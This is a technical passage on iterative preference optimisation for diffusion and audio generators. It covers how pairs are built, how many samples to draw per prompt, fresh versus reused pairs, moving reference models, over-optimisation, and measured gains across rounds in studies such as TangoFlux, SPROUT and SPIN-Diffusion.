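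The choice of external scorer can strongly affect the results. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned SDXL with DPO on pairs chosen using VILA, a scorer that rates visual appeal without using the prompt. The tuned generator scored higher than the original in 81.8% of comparisons on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAScore. Tuning on pairs chosen using VQAScore barely improved VQAScore, with a win rate of 50.6%.

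Lee and colleagues also propose building pairs from several scorers at once. For each scorer, they replace an image's raw score with its average probability of beating the other N − 1 images for the same prompt. This puts all scorers on a scale from 0 to 1, so none dominates because of its units. They then draw the winner from the images that no other image matches or beats on every scorer, and the loser from the images for which no other image scores the same or lower on every scorer. An image can belong to both groups if, for example, it is beautiful but shows the wrong subject, so they remove these images before forming pairs.

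### How many outputs to make per prompt

Making more outputs widens the gap between the best and the worst. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big[1-\Phi(z)^N-\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)^N\Big]\,dz$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The bracket is the probability that $z$ lies between the lowest and the highest score, since it leaves out the cases in which all N scores fall on the same side.

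The gap in score partly reflects error rather than quality. For example, if each score is the sum of the image's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of the expected gap is due to error.

| N | Expected gap in score | Part due to error | Winner really is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 0.56σ | 75% |
| 4 | 2.06σ | 1.03σ | 89% |
| 8 | 2.85σ | 1.42σ | 96% |
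| 16 | 3.53σ | 1.77σ | 99% |

A larger N therefore makes the labels more reliable, but it also selects more strongly for the scorer's errors. If the scorer overrates strong colour, the gap in colourfulness between winners and losers will be wider at N = 16 than at N = 4, and DPO will train the model to produce stronger colour as well as higher quality. The normal distribution is a fairly optimistic assumption here, because if the scorer badly overrates a few images, a large N makes it likely that one of them will be the winner.

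The returns also diminish quickly. Going from 8 outputs per prompt to 16 doubles the compute needed for generation but widens the gap by only 24%. The same compute would cover twice as many prompts at N = 8.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of a wide score gap between the two images in a pair. They made four images per prompt, scored them with ImageReward, and trained with DPO on all six possible pairs, on only the pair with the largest gap, or on only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest-gap pairs gave the fastest and greatest improvement, and training on the smallest-gap pairs gave the least. They explain this with an example of four images scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. DPO treats the preference for the first over the second and the preference for the third over the fourth as equally valid, although the difference between the third and fourth may be noise.

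They also developed a loss that uses all the images, weighting each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean. The four images get weights of roughly 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6. In the ImageReward test, this loss did better than the largest-gap pairs. On a counting task, its results kept improving as the group size grew from 8 images per prompt to 64.

Pairing the best answer with the worst does not keep improving results as N, the number of answers sampled per prompt, grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased N from 5 to 200 on four language models, and performance fluctuated or fell, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find out why, they generated 200 answers per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and those scoring nearest to the mean μ and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then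 trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

The choice of loser mattered most. The best results usually came from pairing a winner near μ + 2σ with a loser near μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, about three points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. A winner near μ + 2σ and a loser near μ + σ gave only 34.63%. Of the six pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, best against worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they read as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be too easy to tell apart from a good one.

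Their practical recipe takes the winner from all N answers and the loser from only five of them. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed scores it lies at about μ − 1.16σ on average. The recipe still worked, reaching 49.1% with 400 answers per prompt, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best answer with the worst. But earlier researchers had reported 48.2% using DPO with just five answers per prompt, so the extra 395 answers added only 0.9 percentage points.

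Image generators may behave differently, and the evidence on them covers a narrower range. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) tuned a generator that makes an image in a single step. It ranked the generator's outputs with PickScore but paired them at random, and its loss is not DPO. PickScore rose from 21.88 before training to 23.24 with 16 candidates per prompt, 23.53 with 24 and 23.57 with 32. The aesthetic score, which was not used in training, followed the same pattern. Because the pairs were random, using more candidates gave a fuller sample of the generator's outputs without making the pairs more extreme.

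The number of candidates, N, can vary between prompts. *BEACON* (2025), a method for language models, starts with three answers and checks after each further one whether another is worth generating, up to a total of 16.

### Fresh pairs against reused pairs

A model learns directly only from the images in its preference pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) includes a theorem that a training step on the DPO loss does not change the likelihood of a good output that is absent from the data. In a real network, training on one picture also changes the likelihood of similar ones, so the theorem is best read as describing the direct effect of the loss.

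A generator that trains on its own outputs must sometimes succeed before it can improve. When Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in pictures, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 28.1%. Wan2.1, a small video generator that they also used for pictures, rose only from 1.1% to 2.3%. Its outputs contained almost no correct examples to use as winners.

Fresh pairs should help here, because a generator that has improved in one round can supply better winners for the next. The most complete test comes from audio. In *TANGOFLUX*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) built a text-to-audio generator of the same name with 515 million parameters. It predicts velocities, as many newer image generators do. They ranked its clips by how well each matched its caption, using CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP.

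Each round began with 20,000 captions drawn at random from a pool of about 45,000. The current generator made five clips per caption, and the clips that CLAP scored highest and lowest formed the pair. With N = 5, the expected gap between their scores is 2.33σ. The generator then trained on the 20,000 pairs for eight epochs, and the resulting model became the starting point and the reference model for the next round. Hung and colleagues ran five rounds this way, and another five in which they reused the same pairs.

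With reused pairs, the CLAP score peaked in round two and then fell, ending below its level after round one. With fresh pairs, it rose until round four. The results were similar on a second measure, which the paper calls KL and for which lower is better. KL rose markedly after round two with reused pairs, ending higher than after round one, but trended downwards throughout with fresh pairs.

Here, an audio-tagging network called PaSST assigns probabilities to labels such as "dog" or "rain", once for the generated clip and once for a real recording with the same caption, and the KL divergence compares the two sets. A falling value means that the sounds in the generated clips are closer to those in the real recordings. In DPO theory, KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model. The PaSST metric doesn't measure this, so the generator may have moved further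 from the reference model in every round even as the value fell.

The CLAP result is not independent, because Hung and colleagues chose the pairs with one CLAP checkpoint and evaluated with another from the same family, and the two probably share many errors. The label KL is computed with PaSST, a different network, and supports the same conclusion. Listeners preferred the finished model to three other systems, but they did not hear the model before preference tuning or clips from different rounds, so we can't tell from their ratings what the rounds contributed.

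The paper plots the round-by-round values without listing them, but gives numbers for three stages. The middle row below comes from a separate one-round test. The Fréchet distance is the audio version of FID.

| Stage | CLAP score (higher is better) | Label KL (lower is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.431 | 1.22 | 80.2 |
| After one round | 0.453 | 1.18 | 79.1 |
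| Finished model | 0.480 | 1.15 | 75.1 |

If the one-round test is representative of the main run, the first round supplied 45% of the total gain in CLAP score. By contrast, only about a fifth of the improvement in Fréchet distance came in that round.

The same one-round test compared these pairs with two existing audio preference datasets. Training on Audio-Alpaca gave a CLAP score of 0.448, and training on BATON, which uses human labels, gave 0.437. For a single round, a ready-made dataset did nearly as well as the generator's own pairs, and the advantage of fresh pairs appeared mostly in later rounds.

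The fresh and reused pairs differ in more than the age of their clips. Over five rounds, the generator trained on each reused pair 40 times but on each fresh pair only eight times. The fresh pairs also brought in new captions, for a total of about 42,600 different ones on average if they were drawn at random, compared with 20,000 for the reused pairs. A third version, with new captions in every round but clips always from the original generator, would have shown how much of the benefit came from sampling the current generator. The result still helps anyone choosing between the two procedures, because making fresh pairs brings all of these changes together.

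Overfitting to the 20,000 reused pairs fits the decline better than over-optimisation, the cause Hung and colleagues suggest. Over-optimisation should have kept the CLAP score rising, but the score fell, at least as measured by the evaluation checkpoint. Replacing the reference model each round would have made the overfitting worse, because it resets the predicted probability for every pair to one half, and the generator then learns from each pair at full strength again.

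A further test supports using CLAP as a scorer, at least for small N. Hung and colleagues generated several clips per caption from the finished model and kept the one that the training checkpoint scored highest. The evaluation score rose from 0.480 for a single clip to 0.494 for the best of 5, 0.499 for the best of 10 and 0.502 for the best of 15. These gains are in the ratio 1 : 1.36 : 1.57, close to the 1 : 1.32 : 1.49 expected if scores are normally distributed. The label KL also improved slightly, and the Fréchet distance hardly changed.

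Some evidence suggests that fresh samples help with images too. Chen and colleagues trained Wan2.1 to draw the right number of objects, using five random seeds, and found that it learned faster and performed better at the end with newly generated images than with a fixed set. They updated the generator continuously with their group loss, so the experiment did not test rounds of DPO. They also warn that a generator trained on its own output loses variety and may eventually collapse, a risk they reduced with a very small learning rate.

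### When the generator gets worse at the winners

In the second TangoFlux experiment, Hung and colleagues trained on reused pairs and measured the generator's average prediction error on the winners and on the losers at the end of each round. Both errors grew in every round, and so did the difference between them, as in case B of the worked example of the DPO loss.

To counter this, they added the ordinary training error on the winner to the DPO loss:

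$$L_{\text{CRPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lVert u_\theta(x^w_t,t) - v^w_t\rVert^2$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the velocity that the generator predicts for the noised winner, and $v^w_t$ is the correct velocity. CRPO, short for CLAP-ranked preference optimisation, is the name of the whole procedure. The added term directly penalises any growth in the winner's error.

The addition slowed the growth. With plain DPO, both errors grew faster after round three, while with CRPO they rose more gradually and stayed closer together. CRPO also had a better CLAP score than DPO, and the two had similar label KL and Fréchet distance.

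Hung and colleagues report that benchmark results improved while the errors on winners and losers were both rising, so growing winner errors did not immediately mean worse audio. In their first experiment, however, the CLAP score on reused pairs fell after round two. They say the improved results came from the training captions, which may explain the difference. A rising winner error is therefore a reason to check the outputs, but it doesn't show on its own that a round has done harm.

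### Choosing the prompts

Some prompts produce useless pairs. If all N images are equally good, or equally bad, the gap between the best and worst is mostly noise. Discarding such prompts after scoring doesn't recover the computing time already used on them. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, generating and scoring images took 56% of the training time.

SPROUT is a method for predicting which prompts are worth using before the generator makes any images. After each update, it records the size of each prompt's gradient relative to the median prompt in the batch, as a measure of how much that prompt's images would change the network. A linear model learns to predict this value from CLIP's embedding of the prompt text, so it can rate all 50,000 prompts in the pool, including those the generator has never used. The method then goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt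 with a probability that rises with its predicted value and never falls below 10%.

Hu and colleagues tested SPROUT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a partial-credit version of GenEval as the training score. Each run had 100 updates, with eight prompts per update and 24 images per prompt. They compared SPROUT with choosing prompts at random and with CGPO, which favours prompts whose earlier images varied in score but has no information about untried ones. The scores are averages over three runs.

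| Prompt selection | GenEval after 100 updates | Average over the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.470 | 0.451 |
| CGPO | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| SPROUT | 0.483 | 0.465 |

The untrained generator scored 0.426. SPROUT scored higher than the other two methods at every checkpoint and reached random selection's final score in about 44 updates instead of 100, a reduction by a factor of 2.27. This factor ranged from 1.17 to 2.55 across runs. Choosing the prompts added 5–7% to the time per update, so most of the saving remains. The comparison counts small updates rather than full DPO rounds.

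SPROUT's average over the learning curve was also higher than that of random selection on four held-out scorers, PickScore, HPSv2.1, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each scorer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. This makes it unlikely that the generator had only learned to score well on GenEval's object detector. SPROUT also had higher final scores on two other prompt-alignment benchmarks, with 67.0 against 64.7 on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, and 0.393 against 0.368 on T2I-CompBench++.

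Selecting prompts also changes what the generator learns. On GenEval prompts with two objects, SPROUT raised the pass rate from 39% to 58%, compared with 51% for random selection. On counting prompts, the pass rate fell from 37% to 34% with SPROUT but rose to 39% with random selection. The overall score does not show that SPROUT improved results on one type of prompt and worsened them on the other.

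The method's predictions are poor, so it is somewhat surprising that it works as well as it does. For prompts not yet tried, the rank correlation between predicted and actual value was 0.03 early in training and 0.17 near the end. Hu and colleagues tried better predictors with 16 prompts per update, but these did not help, and one run with each became unstable. Always taking the prompts with the highest predicted values was less effective on average. It covered between 279 and 461 different prompts instead of about 790, and used a single prompt up to 78 times.

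The benefit was less certain in longer or larger runs. With 16 prompts per update, or with 200 updates, SPROUT still did better than random selection on average, but the confidence intervals for the difference in GenEval score included zero. When runs continued past 100 updates at a constant learning rate, three of the six that used SPROUT or a variant of it collapsed, while neither of the two that used random selection did. Lowering the learning rate after update 100 prevented the collapses, and after 200 updates SPROUT scored 0.507, compared with 0.497 for random selection.

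## Moving the reference model, and why gains shrink

If developers replace the reference model after a round instead of keeping the original, they change the next round's target, even if the scorer, the prompts and β stay the same.

### What k rounds add up to

Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed reward $r$, that there are unlimited pairs, and that the network can represent any distribution of images. Let $p_0$ be the original generator, and leave out the rescaling factor $Z$. The first round then ends at $p_1 \propto p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. If $p_1$ becomes the reference model, the second round multiplies by the same factor again, and so does every later round:

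$$p_2 \propto p_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto p_0\,e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad p_k \propto p_0\,e^{kr/\beta}$$

Running k rounds at β would end at the same generator as a single round at β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 5,000 have the same target as one round at β = 1,000. Because the reference model moves after each round, the constraint keeping the model close to the original generator becomes k times weaker.

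If the original generator stays the reference model, the target is $p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$ in every round. Later rounds can then help only by estimating that target better, for instance from fresh pairs that contain the kinds of images the generator now makes. In theory, the target doesn't depend on which generator made the pairs, as long as any image could appear in them. Replacing the reference model therefore changes the target even when the pairs are reused, as in one of the TangoFlux runs.

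In practice, the learned reward can vary between rounds. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) shows that the exponent then contains the sum of the rewards from all rounds. Over k rounds, a bias that the scorer repeats every time therefore grows k-fold, as fast as the true reward, while errors that vary independently between rounds grow only with the square root of k.

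The same paper gives an upper bound on how far the loop's mean reward can fall below the best possible. With unlimited data, the bound is roughly proportional to β/k. With limited data, it has a second term that grows with the number of rounds and falls with the number of pairs per round, so the guarantee can get weaker if the loop runs too long.

He, Yuan and Gu also tried to speed up the loop by moving each new reference model further in the direction of the last change. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model reached a win rate of 37.53% after two such rounds, compared with 37.65% after three ordinary ones. In the ideal case, this extrapolation has nearly the same effect as lowering β, so it saves rounds without changing the result the loop moves towards.

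### Gains follow the spread of the rewards

To find how much a round adds, treat k as continuous and differentiate $p_k$, writing $\mathbb{E}_k$ for the average over the images that $p_k$ makes:

$$\frac{dp_k}{dk} = \frac{p_k\,(r-\mathbb{E}_k[r])}{\beta}$$

Images that score above the current average become more common, and those below it become rarer. Multiplying by $r$ and summing over all images gives the change in the mean reward:

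$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_k[r]}{dk} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_k(r)}{\beta}$$

The gain from another round depends on how much the generator's images for the same prompt differ in reward. If they all score the same, the round adds nothing, whether the images are excellent or poor.

Suppose good images have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, β is 1, and 20% of the generator's images are good at first. Each round then multiplies the odds of a good image by $e$, or about 2.7.

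| Round | Good images before | Good images after | Gain in percentage points | Variance before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 40% | 65% | 24.4 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 65% | 83% | 18.5 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 83% | 93% | 9.8 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 93% | 97% | 4.2 | 0.06 |

The variance is highest when half of the images are good, so the second round adds the most. After that the gains shrink, even though every round multiplies the odds of a good image by the same factor. Any pass-rate metric, such as GenEval, is likewise capped at 100%.

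Gains can shrink for reasons other than a ceiling on the score. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), a language model's accuracy rose by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points in four successive rounds. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled in the first round but rose by only 3% in the last. The paper suggests that reusing a fixed set of prompts limited the later gains.

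Gains do not have to shrink from round to round. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, multiplying their density by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the width unchanged, so the mean rises by the same amount in every round. If that amount is one standard deviation, only 1 in 740 images from the original generator would score as high as the average image after three rounds, and only 1 in 3.5 million would match the average after five. Any practical set of the original generator's images would contain too few of these, so the loop would need fresh pairs. Scorers such as PickScore have a maximum, however, so gains measured with them must eventually shrink.

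The shape of the distribution determines which pattern appears first. The variance grows while a few images are unusually good, and falls once the outliers are mostly bad. The 20% example switches from the first state to the second at 50%, while a normal distribution stays symmetrical.

The same formula shows when a scorer's bias, such as extra points for strong colour, can dominate training. Once nearly all images are of high quality but still vary in colour, most of the remaining variance in scores comes from colour, and further rounds mainly make the images more colourful.

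### Retraining on selected images

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found a similar link between gain and variance in a loop that uses no losers. In each round the generator makes $K$ images, a chooser picks one with probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model extended to several options, and the next generator trains on the picks. As $K$ grows, this approaches an ideal DPO round at β = 1, so $t$ rounds are equivalent to one at β = $1/t$. For any $K$, they prove that

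$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the original generator can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^r$. Since the mean can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, the variance must eventually fall to zero. Choosing between two images guarantees half the gain of choosing among very many, and choosing among four guarantees three quarters.

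If the original generator sometimes makes images with the top reward, the loop ends with a generator that makes only those images, in the same relative proportions as the original. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, chosen using a reward based on a classifier's probability that the picture showed a plane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to planes.

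A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its top-scoring class. It was designed to favour no class, but the class proportions still drifted apart, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Mixing human-labelled pairs into each round, as SAIL does, may help similarly, although the proofs do not cover DPO.

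Later work relaxes the assumption of a single, fixed preference. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) consider a loop in which a model's owner and its public users both select outputs. They prove that no such loop can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and users equal influence, and remove dependence on the starting model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change along with the model, which adds the risk that those preferences drift.

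### Where practice departs from the ideal

Most automatic scorers label a given pair the same way every time. Under Bradley–Terry, an image that is one point better should still lose 27% of its comparisons, and with labels in that proportion the DPO loss is lowest at a difference of one point. If the better image always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and β no longer sets a finite target. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the difference grew to about 7 in a language model, which corresponds to a predicted win probability of 99.9%. IPO, a variant of DPO, avoids this by penalising the squared distance between the difference and a fixed target.

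Fixed labels also discard the size of the score gap. In the ideal case, halving the spread of rewards cuts the gain to a quarter, because the gain is proportional to the variance. With labels based only on rank, a round might move the typical image to the 84th percentile of the generator's previous outputs. For a normal distribution, that is a gain of one standard deviation, so halving the spread would only halve the gain.

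The labels also become less reliable as a generator's images grow more alike, because the scorer's errors may not shrink as the differences in quality do. With two images per prompt, if the spread of quality halves and the error stays the same, the share of correct labels falls from the 75% calculated earlier to 65%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, studied a language model that judges its own answers. Over four rounds, the gap between winners and losers in GPT-4o-mini's ratings shrank to a ninth of its initial size, and their internal representations became more similar. The researchers prove that the DPO gradient for a pair vanishes as the two representations converge.

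One proposed remedy takes losers from the original model when they score lower than the current model's worst answers, and winners from a temporary model trained one step ahead when they score higher than the current model's best. After two rounds of this, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.69% after four ordinary rounds using about the same compute. A drawback is that the old losers may show faults the current model no longer has.

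A narrow spread of rewards can slow training even when the labels are perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models trained by reinforcement learning in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The minimum time to reach a given gain grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. They also show that a reward model can separate one language model's outputs well and another's poorly. Similarly, a scorer that worked in the first round may separate images from the fourth poorly.

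Finally, real training stops after a limited number of steps, and a network cannot change one kind of image without affecting others. If a round ends before reaching its target, the next round can make some of the remaining gains, so a large second gain may only mean that the first round was too short.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in DPO by training language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third related loss, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

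As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a low β, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model started to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other losses. Neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ordering preference pairs predicted summary quality well, so developers cannot rely on either to decide when to stop training.

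These were single rounds on fixed data. But repeated rounds with a moving reference model act like one round at a lower β, so they may move a generator along the same curve. If the first round passes the peak, the second starts from a degraded model. Fresh pairs could change where the peak lies, but this experiment did not test that.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to the small number of outputs that any dataset covers. Suppose the reference model makes images A and B equally often, two people disagree about which is better, and image C appears in no pair. The DPO loss is then lowest when A and B remain equally likely. A generator that makes only A and B, each half the time, reaches this minimum, but so does one that makes A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98%, even though the labels contain no information about C's quality.

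### How a winner becomes less likely

This freedom allows both images in a pair to become less likely, as in case B of the worked example of the DPO loss. The lost probability goes to other images.

The loser often causes the fall. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two denoising errors, meaning the directions in which changing the network's weights raises each error fastest. Ignoring a factor that scales both equally, a DPO step of size η changes the weights by $-\eta(g_w-g_l)$. For a small step, the winner's error then changes by

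$$\Delta e^w \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 1.5. The step raises the winner's error by 0.5η and the loser's by 7.5η. The margin widens by 7η, which lowers the loss, but the generator gets worse at both images.

A pair's two images share a prompt, so a change that makes the model worse at producing one can easily make it worse at producing the other. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies of language models that attribute the falling likelihood of winners to pairs whose two answers are similar. This would make later rounds riskier if the two images in each pair become more alike. More passes over the same pairs can also make the winners less likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex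 f-Divergences* (2026), all ten tracked winners became steadily less likely under DPO.

A fall in the winning output's likelihood is not always harmful. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an output's likelihood if its true win rate is higher than the current model implies. Right after the reference model is reset, the implied win rate is 50% for every pair. An image that won its one recorded comparison but would lose most others should therefore become less likely. In the summarisation experiments, quality at first improved as the winners' likelihood fell, and declined only when their likelihood fell further.

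Training can also make the losers more likely. Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, found this under three different rewards when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with D3PO, a version of DPO that compares individual denoising steps. This too can lower the loss, provided the winners' likelihood rises faster. Adding a penalty for making losers more likely to their own method raised the aesthetic score from 7.28 to 7.80 on prompts about animals, but HPSv2 (times 100) fell from 28.57 to 28.42.

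### Protecting the winner

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that both errors rose when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, as they had in TangoFlux. Their remedy multiplies the loser's gradient by a weight λ. By the calculation above, the winner's error does not rise as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

when $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive. If it is zero or negative, the loser poses no threat to the winner and keeps its full weight. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 3, the limit is 2/3. At that weight, the winner's error stays the same and the loser's still rises by 4.5η.

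Calculating both gradients for all the network's weights would take a lot of computation, so the method uses gradients with respect to the predicted noise instead. This assumes that changes in the network's output translate into changes in its weights in much the same way for both images. The calculation also holds only for small steps. As a safety margin, Fu and colleagues use just part of the permitted weight, 10% for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40% on SDXL.

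The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 prompts, after one round on human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO with protected winner | 21.74 | 0.2827 | 5.87 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary training on the winners | 21.68 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.66 |

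Protecting the winner clearly improved on plain Diffusion-DPO, but ordinary training on the winners alone did about as well. The protected version gave the loser's gradient only a tenth of the permitted weight, so it probably also learned mostly from the winners.

The improvement was smaller on SDXL. Averaged over five metrics, the protected version beat plain Diffusion-DPO in 55% of comparisons, compared with 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its aesthetic win rate on SDXL was below 50%. On Ovis-U1, a newer model that both generates and edits images, HPSv2 rose from 0.2986 to 0.2997 with DPO and to 0.3082 with the protected version, while GenEval barely changed.

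### Limiting how far the reference model moves

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) directly address the weakening influence of the original generator. During training on Pick-a-Pic, they copied the current generator into the reference model every 32, 64 or 128 steps, in effect dividing one run into many short rounds on different portions of a fixed dataset. When they did this without a limit, frequent updates left the generator unable to make plausible images.

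They therefore measure how far the reference model has moved from the original, using the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a sample of winners. Once the difference exceeds a threshold, 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the reference model stops moving. The generator can continue to change, but its training now uses a fixed reference model that still makes good pictures.

Kang and colleagues compared this with other ways of letting the generator move further. The win rates below are against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

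| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, fixed reference model, β = 5,000 | 69.38% |
| β lowered to 1,000 | 69.46% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 24.37% |
| Reference model returns to the original when it moves too far | 69.58% |
| Reference model stops at the threshold | 76.84% |
| The same, with more emphasis on early denoising steps | 78.83% |

Lowering β had almost no effect, although in the ideal case it is equivalent to moving the reference model. The two runs were not exactly matched, because the reference model could be updated between 7 and 31 times in the 1,000 training steps, enough to weaken the original model's influence by more than a factor of five. The equivalence also applies to generators that have reached their targets, and a little over two passes over the data may not be enough for that. Developers therefore can't assume that a lower β will reproduce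 the effect of several rounds.

All five metrics rose when the reference model moved, so the gain does not depend on a single scorer, but Kang and colleagues report no human ratings. Ordinary training on the winners reached 76.75% in the same test, almost the same as moving the reference model. One likely reason is that many winners in Pick-a-Pic came from generators better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them already improved the model. In a loop with fresh pairs, the winners are the generator's own best outputs, and no one has yet tested Kang's method or Diffusion-SDPO under those conditions.

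## Measured gains in diffusion models, round by round

In theory, gains can shrink, hold steady or grow from one round to the next, depending on how the rewards are spread. The most detailed measurements for diffusion models come from SPIN-Diffusion (2024) and SAIL (2026). Both start from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and report several scores after every round.

### Three rounds of SPIN-Diffusion

Yuan and colleagues used the winning images from Pick-a-Pic as SPIN-Diffusion's fixed set of winners. These images came from two other generators, Dreamlike (a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and an early version of SDXL.

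In each round, the current generator makes new images to serve as the losers, a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model, and training uses a loss of the same form as Diffusion-DPO. The researchers prove that the loss is at its minimum if the generator reproduces the winning images exactly. They also prove that, with a suitable β, the loop does not stop at a generator that ordinary training on the winners could still improve. At best, therefore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 learns to imitate the pictures that Pick-a-Pic users chose.

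The table gives the average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with the gain from each round in brackets.

| Generator | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.20 | 5.77 | 0.816 | 0.2699 |
| Round 1 | 21.67 (+0.47) | 6.12 (+0.35) | 1.013 (+0.197) | 0.2728 (+0.0029) |
| Round 2 | 21.96 (+0.29) | 6.24 (+0.12) | 1.109 (+0.096) | 0.2751 (+0.0023) |
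| Round 3 | 22.00 (+0.05) | 6.25 (+0.01) | 1.124 (+0.015) | 0.2759 (+0.0008) |

Every score rose in every round, but by less each time. The pattern is less regular on the other two prompt sets. On the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark, PickScore rose by 0.38, 0.42 and 0.04, and HPS also gained slightly more in the second round than in the first. On PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 prompts of varied subject and difficulty, ImageReward rose by 0.076 in the first round and 0.089 in the second. PickScore's third-round gain was small on all three sets.

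### Why the third round added so little

Across the three rounds, Yuan and colleagues changed the number of training steps, the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the network's weights) and β, as well as the starting point.

| Round | Steps | Learning rate | β | Sum of learning rates over the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.00002 | 2,000 | 0.00013 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.00002 | 5,000 | 0.0050 |
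| 3 | 200 | 0.00000005 | 5,000 | 0.000005 |

The last column is a rough limit on how far any one weight could move, because the optimiser, AdamW, seldom changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in a single step. The calculation assumes that each round began with the 200 warm-up steps the paper describes, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. On that assumption, round one ended at a quarter of the full rate, and all of round three was warm-up. By this measure, round two could move the weights about 39 times as far as round one, and round three about a thousandth as far as round two.

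A gain of 0.05 in PickScore is therefore to be expected from a round that hardly trained the generator, whether or not there was anything left to learn. Fu and colleagues saw something similar when they applied Diffusion-DPO to FLUX.1-dev, a much larger generator. The model collapsed at their usual learning rate, but at a rate 100 times lower, 0.0000001, its scores stayed close to those of the untuned model. SPIN-Diffusion's third round used half the lower rate, although on a different kind of generator.

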